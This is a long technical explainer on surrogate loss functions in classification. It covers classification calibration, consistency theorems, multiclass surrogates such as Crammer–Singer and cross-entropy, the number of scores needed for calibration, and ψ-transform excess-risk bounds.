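# Surrogate loss functions for classification: when they give the right decisions, and how far this holds for rare events

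## What is a surrogate loss, and why not minimise errors directly?

A surrogate loss is a function that a learning algorithm minimises in place of the quantity its users care about. The idea is used mainly in classification, where a program sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and honest payments. Users want few wrong decisions, but training almost never minimises the number of wrong decisions directly. Instead, it minimises a smoother function of the program's outputs, such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss, in the hope that few wrong decisions follow. Researchers call the loss that matters the *target loss* and the loss that training minimises the *surrogate loss*, and recent papers such as *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) still use these terms. A body of theory, most of it from after 2000, gives conditions under which minimising the surrogate loss also leads to a low target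 loss.

### Scores, margins and risk

In binary classification, each case has an input x and a label y, which is either +1 or −1. For a card payment, x might hold the amount, the hour and the country, and y = +1 might stand for fraud. The classifier computes a real number f(x), called the score, and decides +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The product y·f(x) is called the margin. It is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is the score's distance from zero, where the decision changes. A payment with score −2 has margin +2 if it is honest and −2 if it is fraudulent.

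The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. As a function of the margin, it is a step that equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive. The risk R(f) is the expected loss over the whole population, which for the 0-1 loss is the error rate.

Even the best classifier makes errors, because the same input can come with either label. Two payments may look identical in the bank's records even though one is honest and the other fraudulent. We write η(x) for the probability that the label is positive (+1, here fraud) given the input x. If η(x) = 0.3, predicting "honest" is wrong 30% of the time and predicting "fraud" is wrong 70% of the time. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, therefore predicts +1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and −1 where it is below. Its risk R* is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over all inputs.

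The excess risk of a classifier is R(f) − R*, the part of its error rate that a better function could have avoided. By a standard identity, each input where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier contributes |2η(x) − 1| to the excess risk, and all other inputs contribute nothing. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) uses this identity in its central proof. In the example above, a disagreement contributes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but where η(x) is close to 1/2, it contributes almost nothing.

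Someone training a classifier does not know η or the population. They have a sample of n labelled cases and a hypothesis class H, the set of functions their model can represent. The natural procedure is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in H with the lowest average loss on the sample. With the 0-1 loss, this is the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

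### Why counting errors makes a poor training objective

Most training procedures use gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then takes a small step that reduces the loss. This doesn't work for the error count, because a slight shift in the decision boundary usually moves no cases across it and leaves the count unchanged. Occasionally a case crosses the boundary and the count jumps by one. He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that the gradients are zero everywhere they exist.

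Flatness alone rules out only one family of methods. The more serious obstacle is that minimising errors directly is computationally hard, even for linear classifiers, or halfspaces, which decide by the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If some halfspace separates the two classes perfectly, efficient algorithms can find it. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every data set unless P = NP.

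Accepting an approximate solution does not help much. Early results showed that it is hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the largest possible number of correct labels, and later results showed that progressively looser approximations are hard too. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data almost fitted by a very simple rule, a conjunction of yes-or-no conditions such as "foreign and at night". It proves that, for any constant ε > 0, finding a halfspace that is right on a share 1/2 + ε of the examples is NP-hard, even when such a conjunction is right on a share 1 − ε. For example, when a conjunction fits 99% of the data, finding a linear classifier that fits 51% is still intractable in the worst case, although always predicting the more common class fits at least 50%.

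These theorems concern the worst data sets, which need not resemble real ones. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) points out that the NP-hardness results cover only algorithms that must return a halfspace. For algorithms free to return any classifier, the evidence for hardness rests on cryptographic and average-case assumptions. The difficulty also depends more on the number of features than on the number of cases. By a counting theorem of Thomas Cover from 1965, N points in general position in D dimensions allow only 2·[C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, D)] different linear splits, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. For 150 points with 3 features, that is about 1.1 million splits, few enough for a computer to try them all. With 20 features, it is about 7 × 10²⁴.

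He and Little exploit this. Their exact algorithm takes time of order N^(D+1) for N points and D features, and at most 1.2 seconds for 150 points and 3 features. On six small public data sets, none with more than six features, it made fewer training errors than the usual surrogate methods: 65 against 76 for logistic regression and 79 for a support vector machine on one set of 283 cases, and 54 against 58 for both on a set of 975. An exact minimiser cannot make more training errors than these methods, so the cross-validation results are stronger evidence, and there too the exact solution did better on most of the data sets. Surrogates therefore leave avoidable errors even in simple problems, but exact search takes too long to be practical with more than a handful of features.

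### Convex stand-ins

A margin-based surrogate replaces the step with a function φ of the margin, usually a convex one. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and any local minimum of such a function is also its global minimum. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, each case's margin is too, so φ of the margin is convex in the parameters, and so is its average over the cases. If the set of allowed parameters is also convex, the whole training problem is convex and efficient algorithms can solve it. Support vector machines (hinge loss), logistic regression (logistic loss) and AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into one score (exponential loss), all use convex surrogates in this way.

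The argument relies on both a convex φ and a linear score. In a neural network the score is not linear in the weights, so a convex surrogate does not make the training problem convex. The surrogate still provides a gradient to follow, but following it does not guarantee reaching the global minimum.

Bartlett and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using a surrogate. For some very rich hypothesis classes, a low average of a suitable surrogate loss on the sample gives some assurance of low error on new cases, while low error on the sample gives none.

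The table gives the 0-1 loss and five common surrogates, where m is the margin. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) tabulates the hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses in this form. The sigmoid loss has a steepness parameter k, which is 1 in the last three columns.

| Loss | Formula | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
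| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.89 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(km) | 1.76 | 1 | 0.04 |

The logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm only so that it equals 1 at margin zero. Most software uses the natural logarithm, which rescales the loss without changing its minimiser.

The losses differ most in how heavily they penalise bad mistakes. At margin −5 the exponential loss is about 148 and the hinge loss 6, while the sigmoid loss never reaches 2. A single mislabelled case can therefore dominate training with the exponential loss. The sigmoid loss avoids this but is not convex. The squared loss also penalises confident correct decisions. It is as large at margin 2 as at margin 0, where there is no decision, because it grows as the margin moves away from 1 in either direction.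 A truncated version, which is zero for all margins above 1, removes this penalty.

None of the five surrogates falls below the 0-1 loss, so the average surrogate loss on a data set is an upper bound on the error rate there. However, a classifier with a lower surrogate loss can still make more errors. For example, suppose that on ten cases classifier A gets nine right with margin 1 and one badly wrong with margin −10, for a total hinge loss of 11. Classifier B gets seven right with margin 1 and three slightly wrong with margin −0.1, for a total of 3.3. Minimising hinge loss would select B, which makes three errors to A's one.

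### Three sources of error

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a classifier trained on a surrogate can do worse than the Bayes classifier.

- **Finite data.** The sample differs from the population by chance, and the function that looks best on 200 payments may not be the best in H. This is estimation error.
- **A limited function class.** H may not contain a function that decides as the Bayes classifier does. If fraud clusters at very small and very large amounts, no single cut-off on the amount will do. This is approximation error.
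- **The surrogate itself.** Even with the whole population to learn from and every function available, the minimum of the surrogate risk could lie at a function whose scores have the wrong signs.

For a fixed loss, the excess risk splits exactly into estimation and approximation error:

R(f) − R* = [R(f) − inf R(h)] + [inf R(h) − R*],

where inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any function h in H can reach. More data reduces the left bracket. A larger class reduces the right one, usually at the price of needing more data. Neither repairs a surrogate with its minimum in the wrong place. To study that problem alone, Bartlett and colleagues assume the entire population and let f be any measurable function, which in practice means any function at all. Guarantees from that setting are about the surrogate only. Classifier B above could win because the class on offer was too small to contain anything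 better than A and B, and in such a case the surrogate and the limits of the class do their damage together.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Classification calibration is the property that makes a surrogate safe in the unrestricted setting. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, at every input where η(x) is not 1/2, any score of the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. One can check this from the formula for φ, without any data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) uses the term "calibration" for a property of this kind.

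Forecasters use the word "calibrated" differently. They call a set of forecasts calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. This property depends on how those particular forecasts compare with what happens, and it has little to do with good decisions. A forecaster who gives every payment a probability of fraud equal to the base rate, the overall share of payments that are fraudulent, is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

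Losses that reward honest probabilities are called proper. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, define them through the expected loss of a forecast q when the true probability is η:

L(η, q) = η·ℓ(+1, q) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−1, q).

The loss ℓ is proper if q = η minimises this expression for every η, and strictly proper if it is always the only minimiser. The log loss is −ln q when the label is positive and −ln(1 − q) when it is negative. The derivative of its expected value is −η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = η, so the log loss is strictly proper. The distance between forecast and outcome (1 − q for a positive label, q for a negative one) is not a proper loss. At η = 0.3 its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% minimises the expected loss by forecasting zero. The 0-1 loss, with forecasts converted to labels at a threshold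 of 1/2, is proper but not strictly proper, since at η = 0.3 every forecast below 1/2 gives the same expected loss.

For some surrogates, a fixed formula converts the ideal score at an input into η, the probability of the positive class there. The ideal score is ln(η/(1 − η)) for the logistic loss, half of that for the exponential loss, and 2η − 1 for the squared loss, and each expression can be solved for η. These expressions assume that the score minimises the expected loss over the whole population, with no restriction on the scoring function, so a model trained on little data can report probabilities that are badly off.

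The hinge loss has no such formula. For scores s between −1 and 1, its expected value is 1 + s(1 − 2η), a straight line in s, so the minimum is at s = 1 when η is above 1/2 and at s = −1 when η is below 1/2. Inputs with η = 0.51 and η = 0.99 therefore have the same ideal score, which gives the right decision for both but cannot be used to recover η. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, link this loss of information to a known advantage of support vector machines, the sparseness of their solutions, which often depend on only a fraction of the training cases. They show that this sparseness does not occur when the scores determine the probabilities unambiguously.

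Decisions at the 1/2 threshold don't require a score that distinguishes a 1% chance from a 6% chance, but other decisions can when one kind of error is worse than the other. A bank that wants to stop every payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud can convert that figure into a cut-off on a logistic score. It can't do this with a hinge score, because the ideal hinge score is −1 at both 1% and 6%.

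## Which surrogate losses lead to the decisions with the fewest errors?

When both kinds of error are equally bad, only the sign of the score matters. A surrogate loss is then good enough if the scores that minimize its expected value have the same signs as the Bayes classifier's decisions. The hinge loss meets this requirement, but some losses that look just as reasonable do not. For a convex loss, the slope at margin zero shows whether the requirement is met. With three or more classes there is no such simple test, and a well-known extension of the hinge loss does not always lead to the Bayes classifier's decisions.

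### One input at a time

Suppose the learner knows the whole population and can choose any function f. It can then choose the score at each input independently, so finding the best f splits into one problem per input. Each problem depends only on the input's η, the probability that its label is positive.

Take an input with probability η and give it the score s. The margin is s with probability η and −s with probability 1 − η, so the expected surrogate loss at this input, the *conditional surrogate risk*, is

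C(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

Bartlett and colleagues compare two minima of this function. The first, H(η), is its lowest value over all scores and is unrelated to the hypothesis class H. The second, H⁻(η), is its lowest value over the scores that fail to give the right decision. These are the scores at or below zero when η is above 1/2, and at or above zero when η is below 1/2. A score of exactly zero counts as a failure because the decision there depends on an arbitrary rule for ties. For some losses, C(s) keeps falling towards a limit it never reaches, and the limit is used instead of the lowest value.

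A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2. The definition excludes η = 1/2 because either decision is then wrong half the time.

Three of the common surrogates show how this works at η = 0.7, where the right decision is positive.

- **Exponential loss.** C(s) = 0.7e^(−s) + 0.3e^s. Its derivative is zero when e^(2s) = 7/3, so the best score is ½ ln(7/3), about 0.42. The expected loss there is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), about 0.917.
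- **Hinge loss.** Between −1 and 1, C(s) = 1 − 0.4s. The best score is 1, as for every η above 1/2, and the expected loss there is 0.6.
- **Squared loss.** C(s) = 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3(1 + s)² = 1 − 0.8s + s². The best score is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.84.

All three best scores are positive, as they should be. If we allow only scores at or below zero, the best score is zero for each loss, and the expected loss is 1. The gap between H⁻ and H is about 0.08 for the exponential loss, 0.4 for the hinge loss and 0.16 for the squared loss. Calibration requires only that the gap is positive, but the size of the gap affects how many errors can remain when training stops short of the minimum.

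### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and its derivative there is negative, so there is no need to check every η separately.

The proof needs only the slopes of φ on either side of zero. Let a be the slope just to the left and b the slope just to the right. A convex function has both, with a ≤ b, and it is differentiable at zero when a = b. As s increases from zero, φ(s) changes at the rate b and φ(−s) at the rate −a. The slope of C just to the right of zero is therefore

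D = ηb − (1 − η)a.

When η is above 1/2, the right decision needs a positive score. C is convex because it is a weighted sum of convex functions.

1. Suppose D is zero or positive. A convex function that does not fall immediately to the right of zero cannot fall below its value at zero further on. No positive score does better than zero, so H⁻(η) = H(η) and the loss fails at this η.
2. Suppose D is negative. Then some small positive score does better than zero. No negative score can also do better, because a convex function that was lower on both sides of zero would have to be lower at zero too. The best score without the right sign is therefore zero, so H⁻(η) = φ(0), which is above H(η). The loss passes at this η.
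3. So the loss passes at every η above 1/2 exactly when D is always negative there. If a = b, then D = (2η − 1)a, which is negative exactly when a is. If a < b, then D equals (b − a)/2 at η = 1/2, which is positive. D varies continuously with η, so it is still positive for η slightly above 1/2, and the loss fails there.
4. For η below 1/2, exchanging the two labels gives the same argument.

The slope at zero is −1 for the exponential and hinge losses, −2 for the squared loss and about −0.72 for the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms, so all four pass. The loss |1 − m|^p, where m is the margin, also passes for any power p above 1. Leo Breiman used the fifth power in his boosting algorithm ARC-X4. The hinge loss has a corner at margin 1, which doesn't affect its slope at zero.

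### Two convex losses that fail

The perceptron loss, named after an early linear classifier, is max(0, −m). It is zero for correct decisions and grows with the size of the score for wrong ones. Its graph is the hinge loss's, shifted one unit to the left, so its corner is at zero, with slope −1 to the left and 0 to the right.

The expected loss is (1 − η)s for a positive score s and η|s| for a negative one. For any η strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum is at s = 0. A model that scores every input zero therefore achieves the lowest possible surrogate risk, even though its scores don't depend on the input.

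Changing the rule for ties would not help. At η = 0.7, the scores −1, −0.1 and −0.01 have expected perceptron losses of 0.7, 0.07 and 0.007. The surrogate risk approaches its minimum of zero while the decision stays wrong, with an error rate of 70% instead of 30%. Dividing all scores by ten divides the perceptron loss by ten without changing any decision. Shrinking the scores does not reduce the hinge loss in this way, because the hinge loss also penalises small positive margins.

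Bartlett and colleagues construct the second example, a loss that equals e^(−2m) for margins at or below zero and e^(−m) above zero. It looks better behaved than the first because it is strictly convex, always decreases as the margin grows, and never lies below the 0-1 loss. However, its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. The slope of C just to the right of zero is then D = 2 − 3η, which is positive for every η below 2/3. By symmetry, C also rises to the left of zero for every η above 1/3. The best score is therefore zero for every η from 1/3 to 2/3.

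This leaves a wide band of inputs where the best score doesn't indicate the right decision. If every input has η = 2/3 and ties count as negative, a perfect minimiser of this loss is wrong two-thirds of the time, while always deciding positive would be wrong one-third of the time. At η = 0.7, just outside the band, the best score is ⅓ ln(7/6), about 0.05, which has the right sign.

A loss can be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss without being calibrated, and the kinked loss is an example. However, Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated loss, when multiplied by some positive constant, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The perceptron loss fails even this condition because it is zero at margin zero.

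The upper bound is also loose when the loss is calibrated. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) point out in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* that the lowest expected hinge loss at an input is twice the lowest error rate. At η = 0.7, the bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 60%, while the minimiser of the hinge loss is wrong 30% of the time.

### Calibration without convexity

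The derivative test covers only convex losses, but the definition applies to any non-negative loss. For the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m), with its steepness set to 1, the expected loss simplifies to

C(s) = 1 − (2η − 1)·tanh(s).

At η = 0.7 this is 1 − 0.4·tanh(s). It equals 1 at s = 0 and falls towards 0.6 as the score grows, without reaching it. For scores at or below zero it is at least 1. So H⁻(0.7) = 1 is greater than H(0.7) = 0.6, and the loss meets the condition at η = 0.7. The same calculation works for every η other than 1/2, so the sigmoid loss is classification-calibrated.

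Calibration concerns where a loss has its minimum, so a calibrated loss can still be hard to minimize. The 0-1 loss, for instance, is calibrated but is a poor training objective. The sigmoid loss has a milder version of the same problem. If an input with η = 0.7 has a score of −5, the slope of the expected sigmoid loss is about −0.00007, compared with −0.7 for the hinge loss. Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss would barely move this score, even though it is far on the wrong side of zero.

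### From one input to the whole population

Calibration is a condition at single inputs, whereas training works with averages over many inputs and never reaches the exact minimum. Calibration is still useful because it is equivalent to a guarantee about whole populations. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a non-negative loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is consistent. A loss is consistent if, for every population and every sequence of measurable functions, the error rate approaches the Bayes error rate whenever the surrogate risk approaches its minimum.

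To see why calibration is sufficient, choose a small number δ and divide the inputs into two groups.

- Where η is within δ of 1/2, a wrong decision adds at most 2δ to the excess error rate.
- Everywhere else, a wrong decision adds at least some fixed amount g to the excess surrogate risk, where g is the smallest gap between H⁻(η) and H(η) for these values of η. The gap is positive at each of them and changes continuously with η, so g is positive.

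If the total excess surrogate risk is ε, wrong decisions in the second group can affect at most a share ε/g of the population, so the excess error rate is at most 2δ + ε/g. The second term vanishes as training improves and ε goes to zero, and we can make δ as small as we like. Bartlett and colleagues use a different argument, which also gives the best possible bound on the excess error for each ε.

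The converse uses a counterexample. If a loss is not calibrated, there is some η other than 1/2 at which scores without the right sign bring the expected loss as close as we like to H(η). In a population that consists of a single input with this η, those scores drive the surrogate risk to its minimum while the decision stays wrong. (If the scores are exactly zero, we choose η on the side of 1/2 where the rule for ties gives the wrong answer.)

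A population built for the purpose may not resemble a real one. The kinked loss gives the right decisions wherever η is below 1/3 or above 2/3, so it would do no harm in a population without very uncertain inputs. We need calibration when we know nothing about the population. The theorem also assumes that the learner can use any measurable function. If the learner is restricted to a smaller class, a calibrated loss can fail while an uncalibrated one does well.

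Several researchers reached parts of this result at about the same time. In 2004, Yi Lin studied the pointwise condition, which he called Fisher consistency, and Tong Zhang proved bounds relating the two excess risks for convex losses that satisfy some further conditions. Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis proved consistency for losses that are strictly convex, differentiable and monotone, which excludes the hinge loss. Ingo Steinwart covered support vector machines in 2005 and showed that every continuous calibrated loss is consistent. In 2007 he extended the theory to very general learning problems. According to Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, the tools he developed there are so abstract that applying them to a particular multiclass loss still takes considerable effort.

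### Three or more classes

With k classes, each input has class probabilities p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1. The usual model computes a score for each class, u₁, …, u_k, and predicts the class with the highest score. The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable class.

Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed a natural extension of the hinge loss in 2001. If the true class is y, the loss is

max over all other classes j of max(0, 1 − (u_y − u_j)).

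It is zero when the true class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least 1. With two classes, it is the hinge loss applied to the difference between the two scores.

Now consider an input with class probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whichever class is true. Suppose we give the first class a lead of t, with t between 0 and 1. The loss falls to 1 − t if the first class is true, which happens 40% of the time, and rises to 1 + t otherwise. The expected loss is

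0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t,

so any lead for the right class makes it worse.

No other choice of scores does better. Suppose the class with the highest score has probability p, and its score exceeds the runner-up's by g. The loss is at least 1 − g if that class is true and at least 1 + g if any other class is, so the expected loss is at least 1 + g(1 − 2p). When every class has a probability below 1/2, the expected loss is therefore at least 1. For probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it equals 1 only if all three scores are equal.

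Equal scores are also best for (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), where the right decision is the second class, so no rule for turning scores into decisions can be right in both cases. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) use this argument in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* to show that the Crammer–Singer loss is not calibrated for the 0-1 loss. Zhang and, separately, Tewari and Bartlett had already shown this by 2007.

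If one class has a probability p above 1/2, the factor 1 − 2p is negative for that class, so a lead of 1 for it is best and the loss selects the right class. With two classes, one always has a probability above 1/2 unless they are tied, so the problem appears only with three or more classes.

Calibration depends on the target as well as the surrogate. Ramaswamy and Agarwal show that, with three classes, the same Crammer–Singer loss is calibrated for two other targets. The first lets the classifier abstain and counts an abstention as half an error. Abstaining is then right whenever no class has a probability above 1/2, which is exactly when the best scores are equal. The second applies to ordered classes, such as one, two or three stars, and counts how many steps the decision is from the truth. The best decision is then the median class, which is always the middle one if no class has a probability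 above 1/2, so equal scores can safely be read as "two stars".

### Why cross-entropy succeeds

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural network classifiers, extends the logistic loss to several classes. It first converts the scores into forecasts q_j = e^(u_j) / (e^(u₁) + … + e^(u_k)), which are positive and add up to 1. If the true class is y, the loss is −ln q_y. The expected loss is

−(p₁ ln q₁ + … + p_k ln q_k) = entropy of p + KL(p, q).

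The entropy does not depend on the scores. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Reid and Williamson describe the same structure for every proper loss with two classes. In each case, the excess expected loss is a Bregman divergence, a distance-like quantity derived from a convex function.

The best forecast is therefore p itself, and since a higher score always means a higher forecast, the most probable class gets the top score. When p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the lowest expected loss is about 1.089. A forecast can lead to choosing the second class only if q₂ is at least as large as q₁, and the best such forecast, (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), has an expected loss of about 1.096.

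The gap is small but always positive. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least half the square of the total absolute difference between p and q, so for a wrong decision it is at least ½(p_top − p_chosen)², where p_top is the probability of the most probable class and p_chosen that of the chosen one. Cross-entropy is therefore calibrated for any number of classes. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári derive explicit functions for converting its excess risk into excess error, and do the same for the one-versus-all approach, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for each class.

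### Corners and flat spots

Tewari and Bartlett explain these successes and failures geometrically in their 2007 paper on multiclass losses, which is separate from their study of sparseness. Each list of scores produces k possible losses, one for each possible true class. We can plot these losses as a point in k-dimensional space, and the points for all lists of scores form a surface. The expected loss is the average of a point's coordinates, weighted by the class probabilities p. To minimise it, we slide a flat sheet, tilted according to p, towards the surface until the two touch.

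On a smooth part of the surface, each point touches a sheet at only one tilt, so the point determines p. At a corner, sheets with many different tilts touch the same point. For the loss to be calibrated, all the lists of probabilities that share a corner must also share a most probable class. With three classes, the Crammer–Singer surface has a corner at (1, 1, 1), the point for equal scores. Every p in which no class exceeds 1/2 shares this corner, including (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Their most probable classes differ, so the loss is not calibrated.

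The kinked binary loss fails in the same way. A score of zero, where the loss has a corner, minimises the expected loss for every η from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the optimal decision changes at 1/2. The ordinary hinge loss also has corners, but the score of 1 at one of them minimises the expected loss only when η is at least 1/2, and the same decision is optimal for all those values.

Corners are therefore acceptable if they are in the right places, and a hinge-type loss can work for several classes. Lee, Lin and Wahba proposed one in 2004, and Tewari and Bartlett's framework confirms that it is calibrated. The scores must add up to zero, and when the true class is y, the loss is the sum of max(0, u_j + 1/(k − 1)) over the other classes j. When the class probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), equal scores have an expected loss of 1. The best scores are (1, −½, −½), which have an expected loss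 of 0.9 and rank the most probable class highest.

### How many scores does a model need?

All these multiclass losses use one score per class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, such as when each possible sequence of labels for a sentence is a class. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the *convex calibration dimension* of a target loss as the smallest number of scores a convex surrogate can use and still be calibrated for that loss. They prove that this number is k − 1 for the 0-1 loss with k classes.

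For every target loss on k classes, k − 1 scores are enough to find the best decision. A squared loss can train each score to equal the probability of one class. The probabilities add up to 1, so these k − 1 determine the last, and a decision rule can then compute the best decision from the full list.

To see why fewer scores are not enough, suppose the model outputs d scores and all k classes are equally likely at some input. Let u be the best list of scores for that input, and assume for simplicity that the loss is smooth.

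1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Each class has its own loss gradient at u, a list of d numbers, and these k gradients average to zero.
2. For other class probabilities q, the same u is still best if the gradients, weighted by q, add up to zero. This gives d linear equations. The requirement that q adds up to 1 is one more.
3. There are k unknowns. If d is less than k − 1, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the solutions include a whole line through the point where all classes are equally likely.
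4. Moving along this line in one direction makes some classes more probable and others less so. Moving in the other direction does the reverse. The most probable class on one side is therefore among the least probable on the other.
5. But u is the best list of scores on both sides, and it can lead to only one decision.

A complete proof also has to deal with corners and with losses that never reach their minimum. In *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) develop a general version by asking which property of the probabilities can be determined from a loss's minimiser. Their method recovers Ramaswamy and Agarwal's lower bound and improves on it for classification with an option to abstain.

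Other targets can need far fewer scores, as Ramaswamy and Agarwal's results show.

| Target loss | Scores needed by a convex calibrated surrogate |
|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, k classes | exactly k − 1 |
| Distance between ordered classes | 1 |
| 0-1 loss with abstention at cost 1/2, k classes | at most of the order of ln k |
| Number of wrong bits in an r-bit label (2^r classes) | at most r |
| Number of wrongly ordered pairs among r documents | between r(r − 1)/2 − 2 and r(r − 1)/2 |

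The last row matters for search engines, which commonly give each document a single score and sort by it. Ten documents then get ten scores, but a convex surrogate needs at least 43 to be calibrated for wrongly ordered pairs.

### Fewer scores, weaker guarantees

The lower bound on the number of scores for the 0-1 loss comes from inputs where all classes are almost equally likely. If such inputs are rare, it may be sensible to give up the guarantee on them in order to use far fewer scores. *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way to do this. The method places each class at a corner of a shape in d dimensions and trains the model's d scores with the squared distance to the true class's corner. The best scores are then the average of the corners, weighted by the class probabilities, and the decision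 is the class whose corner is nearest to the scores.

Suppose that four classes a, b, c and d occupy the corners of a square, in that order. The probability-weighted average of the corners is the centre of the square if a and c each have probability 1/2, and also if b and d do. The decision rule must assign a single class to the centre, and that class has probability zero in one of the two cases. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination and prove that it can occur with every embedding of this kind that represents k classes in fewer than k − 1 dimensions. They advise against using such embeddings in medicine or law without human intervention. This is a reasonable precaution, but the theorem shows only that some class probabilities lead to hallucinations, and the researchers leave open how often these probabilities occur in practice.

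They also prove that every such embedding is calibrated if the most probable class is probable enough at every input, with a threshold that depends on the shape. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so it can represent 1,024 classes with ten scores, while the full guarantee requires 1,023. The cube embedding is calibrated if the top class always has a probability above 1/2, because the corners on the opposite side from the top class in each dimension then have a total weight below 1/2, and the average has the same sign as the top class's corner. The Crammer–Singer loss works under the same condition but uses a score for every class.

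Representing more classes in the same number of dimensions requires more certainty about the most likely class. Nueve and colleagues also represent the d! possible rankings of d items in d dimensions, but they guarantee calibration only when the most likely ranking has a probability above 1 − 1/d. For five items, five scores represent 120 rankings, and the guarantee requires one ranking to have a probability above 80%. Few ranking problems are likely to meet this condition.

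Their last method keeps the full guarantee by splitting the task into several smaller problems. Each problem arranges the k classes in k/2 pairs and gives each pair its own axis, with one class at +1 and the other at −1. The best score on an axis is the difference between the two classes' probabilities, so its sign shows which class is more probable. As in a round-robin tournament, k − 1 problems are enough to compare every pair, and the class that wins all its comparisons is the most probable. With imperfect models the comparisons can contradict each other, for instance if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so the method needs another rule to settle such conflicts. It also needs more scores in total. For 100 classes, it uses 99 problems with 50 scores each, or 4,950 scores, while a single calibrated surrogate uses 99. However, each problem is smaller, and separate machines can train them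 at the same time.

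## How many errors can remain when the surrogate loss is almost minimised?

With a calibrated loss, the error rate approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own, but in practice training stops short of that minimum. The number of avoidable errors that can remain depends on the loss. With the hinge loss, the excess error rate is never larger than the excess surrogate risk. With the logistic loss, it can be roughly as large as the square root of the excess surrogate risk, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows an excess error rate of almost 12%.

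The excess surrogate risk is the gap between a model's surrogate risk and the lowest possible one. Training software displays only the loss, not this gap. If every input has η = 0.7, the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.6, so a model with a hinge risk of 0.61 has an excess of 0.01. In real problems, the lowest possible risk is unknown because it depends on η, which is also unknown. A bank therefore can't use its training loss to work out how many avoidable errors its model makes, but it can compare how much protection different losses offer against them.

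### The ψ-transform

A wrong decision at an input adds θ = |2η − 1| to the excess error rate and at least the gap H⁻(η) − H(η) to the excess surrogate risk, with both amounts weighted by how common the input is.

Bartlett and colleagues turn the gap into a function of θ, which they call the ψ-transform. For a convex calibrated loss, the best score without the right sign is zero, so

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

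For other losses, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the gap. If R_φ(f) is the surrogate risk of f and R_φ* is the lowest value that any function can reach, then

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The excess error rate is the average of a quantity Z, which equals θ where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier and 0 everywhere else.
2. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that ψ of the average of Z is at most the average of ψ(Z). Since ψ(0) = 0, only the wrongly decided inputs contribute to that average.
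3. At a wrongly decided input, ψ(θ) is at most H⁻(η) − H(η). The model's score there lacks the right sign, so its expected surrogate loss is at least H⁻(η). Hence ψ(θ) is at most the excess surrogate loss at that input.
4. At every other input, the excess surrogate loss is zero or more. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

ψ has to be convex for Jensen's inequality to apply. For some non-convex losses the gap itself is not convex, and Bartlett and colleagues construct one where it is 0 at θ = 0, 1.75 at θ = 1/2 and 3 at θ = 1. A population with half its inputs at θ = 0 and half at θ = 1 can reach an excess error rate of 1/2 with an average gap of 1.5, below the 1.75 at θ = 1/2. The correct transform for this loss is the straight line 3θ.

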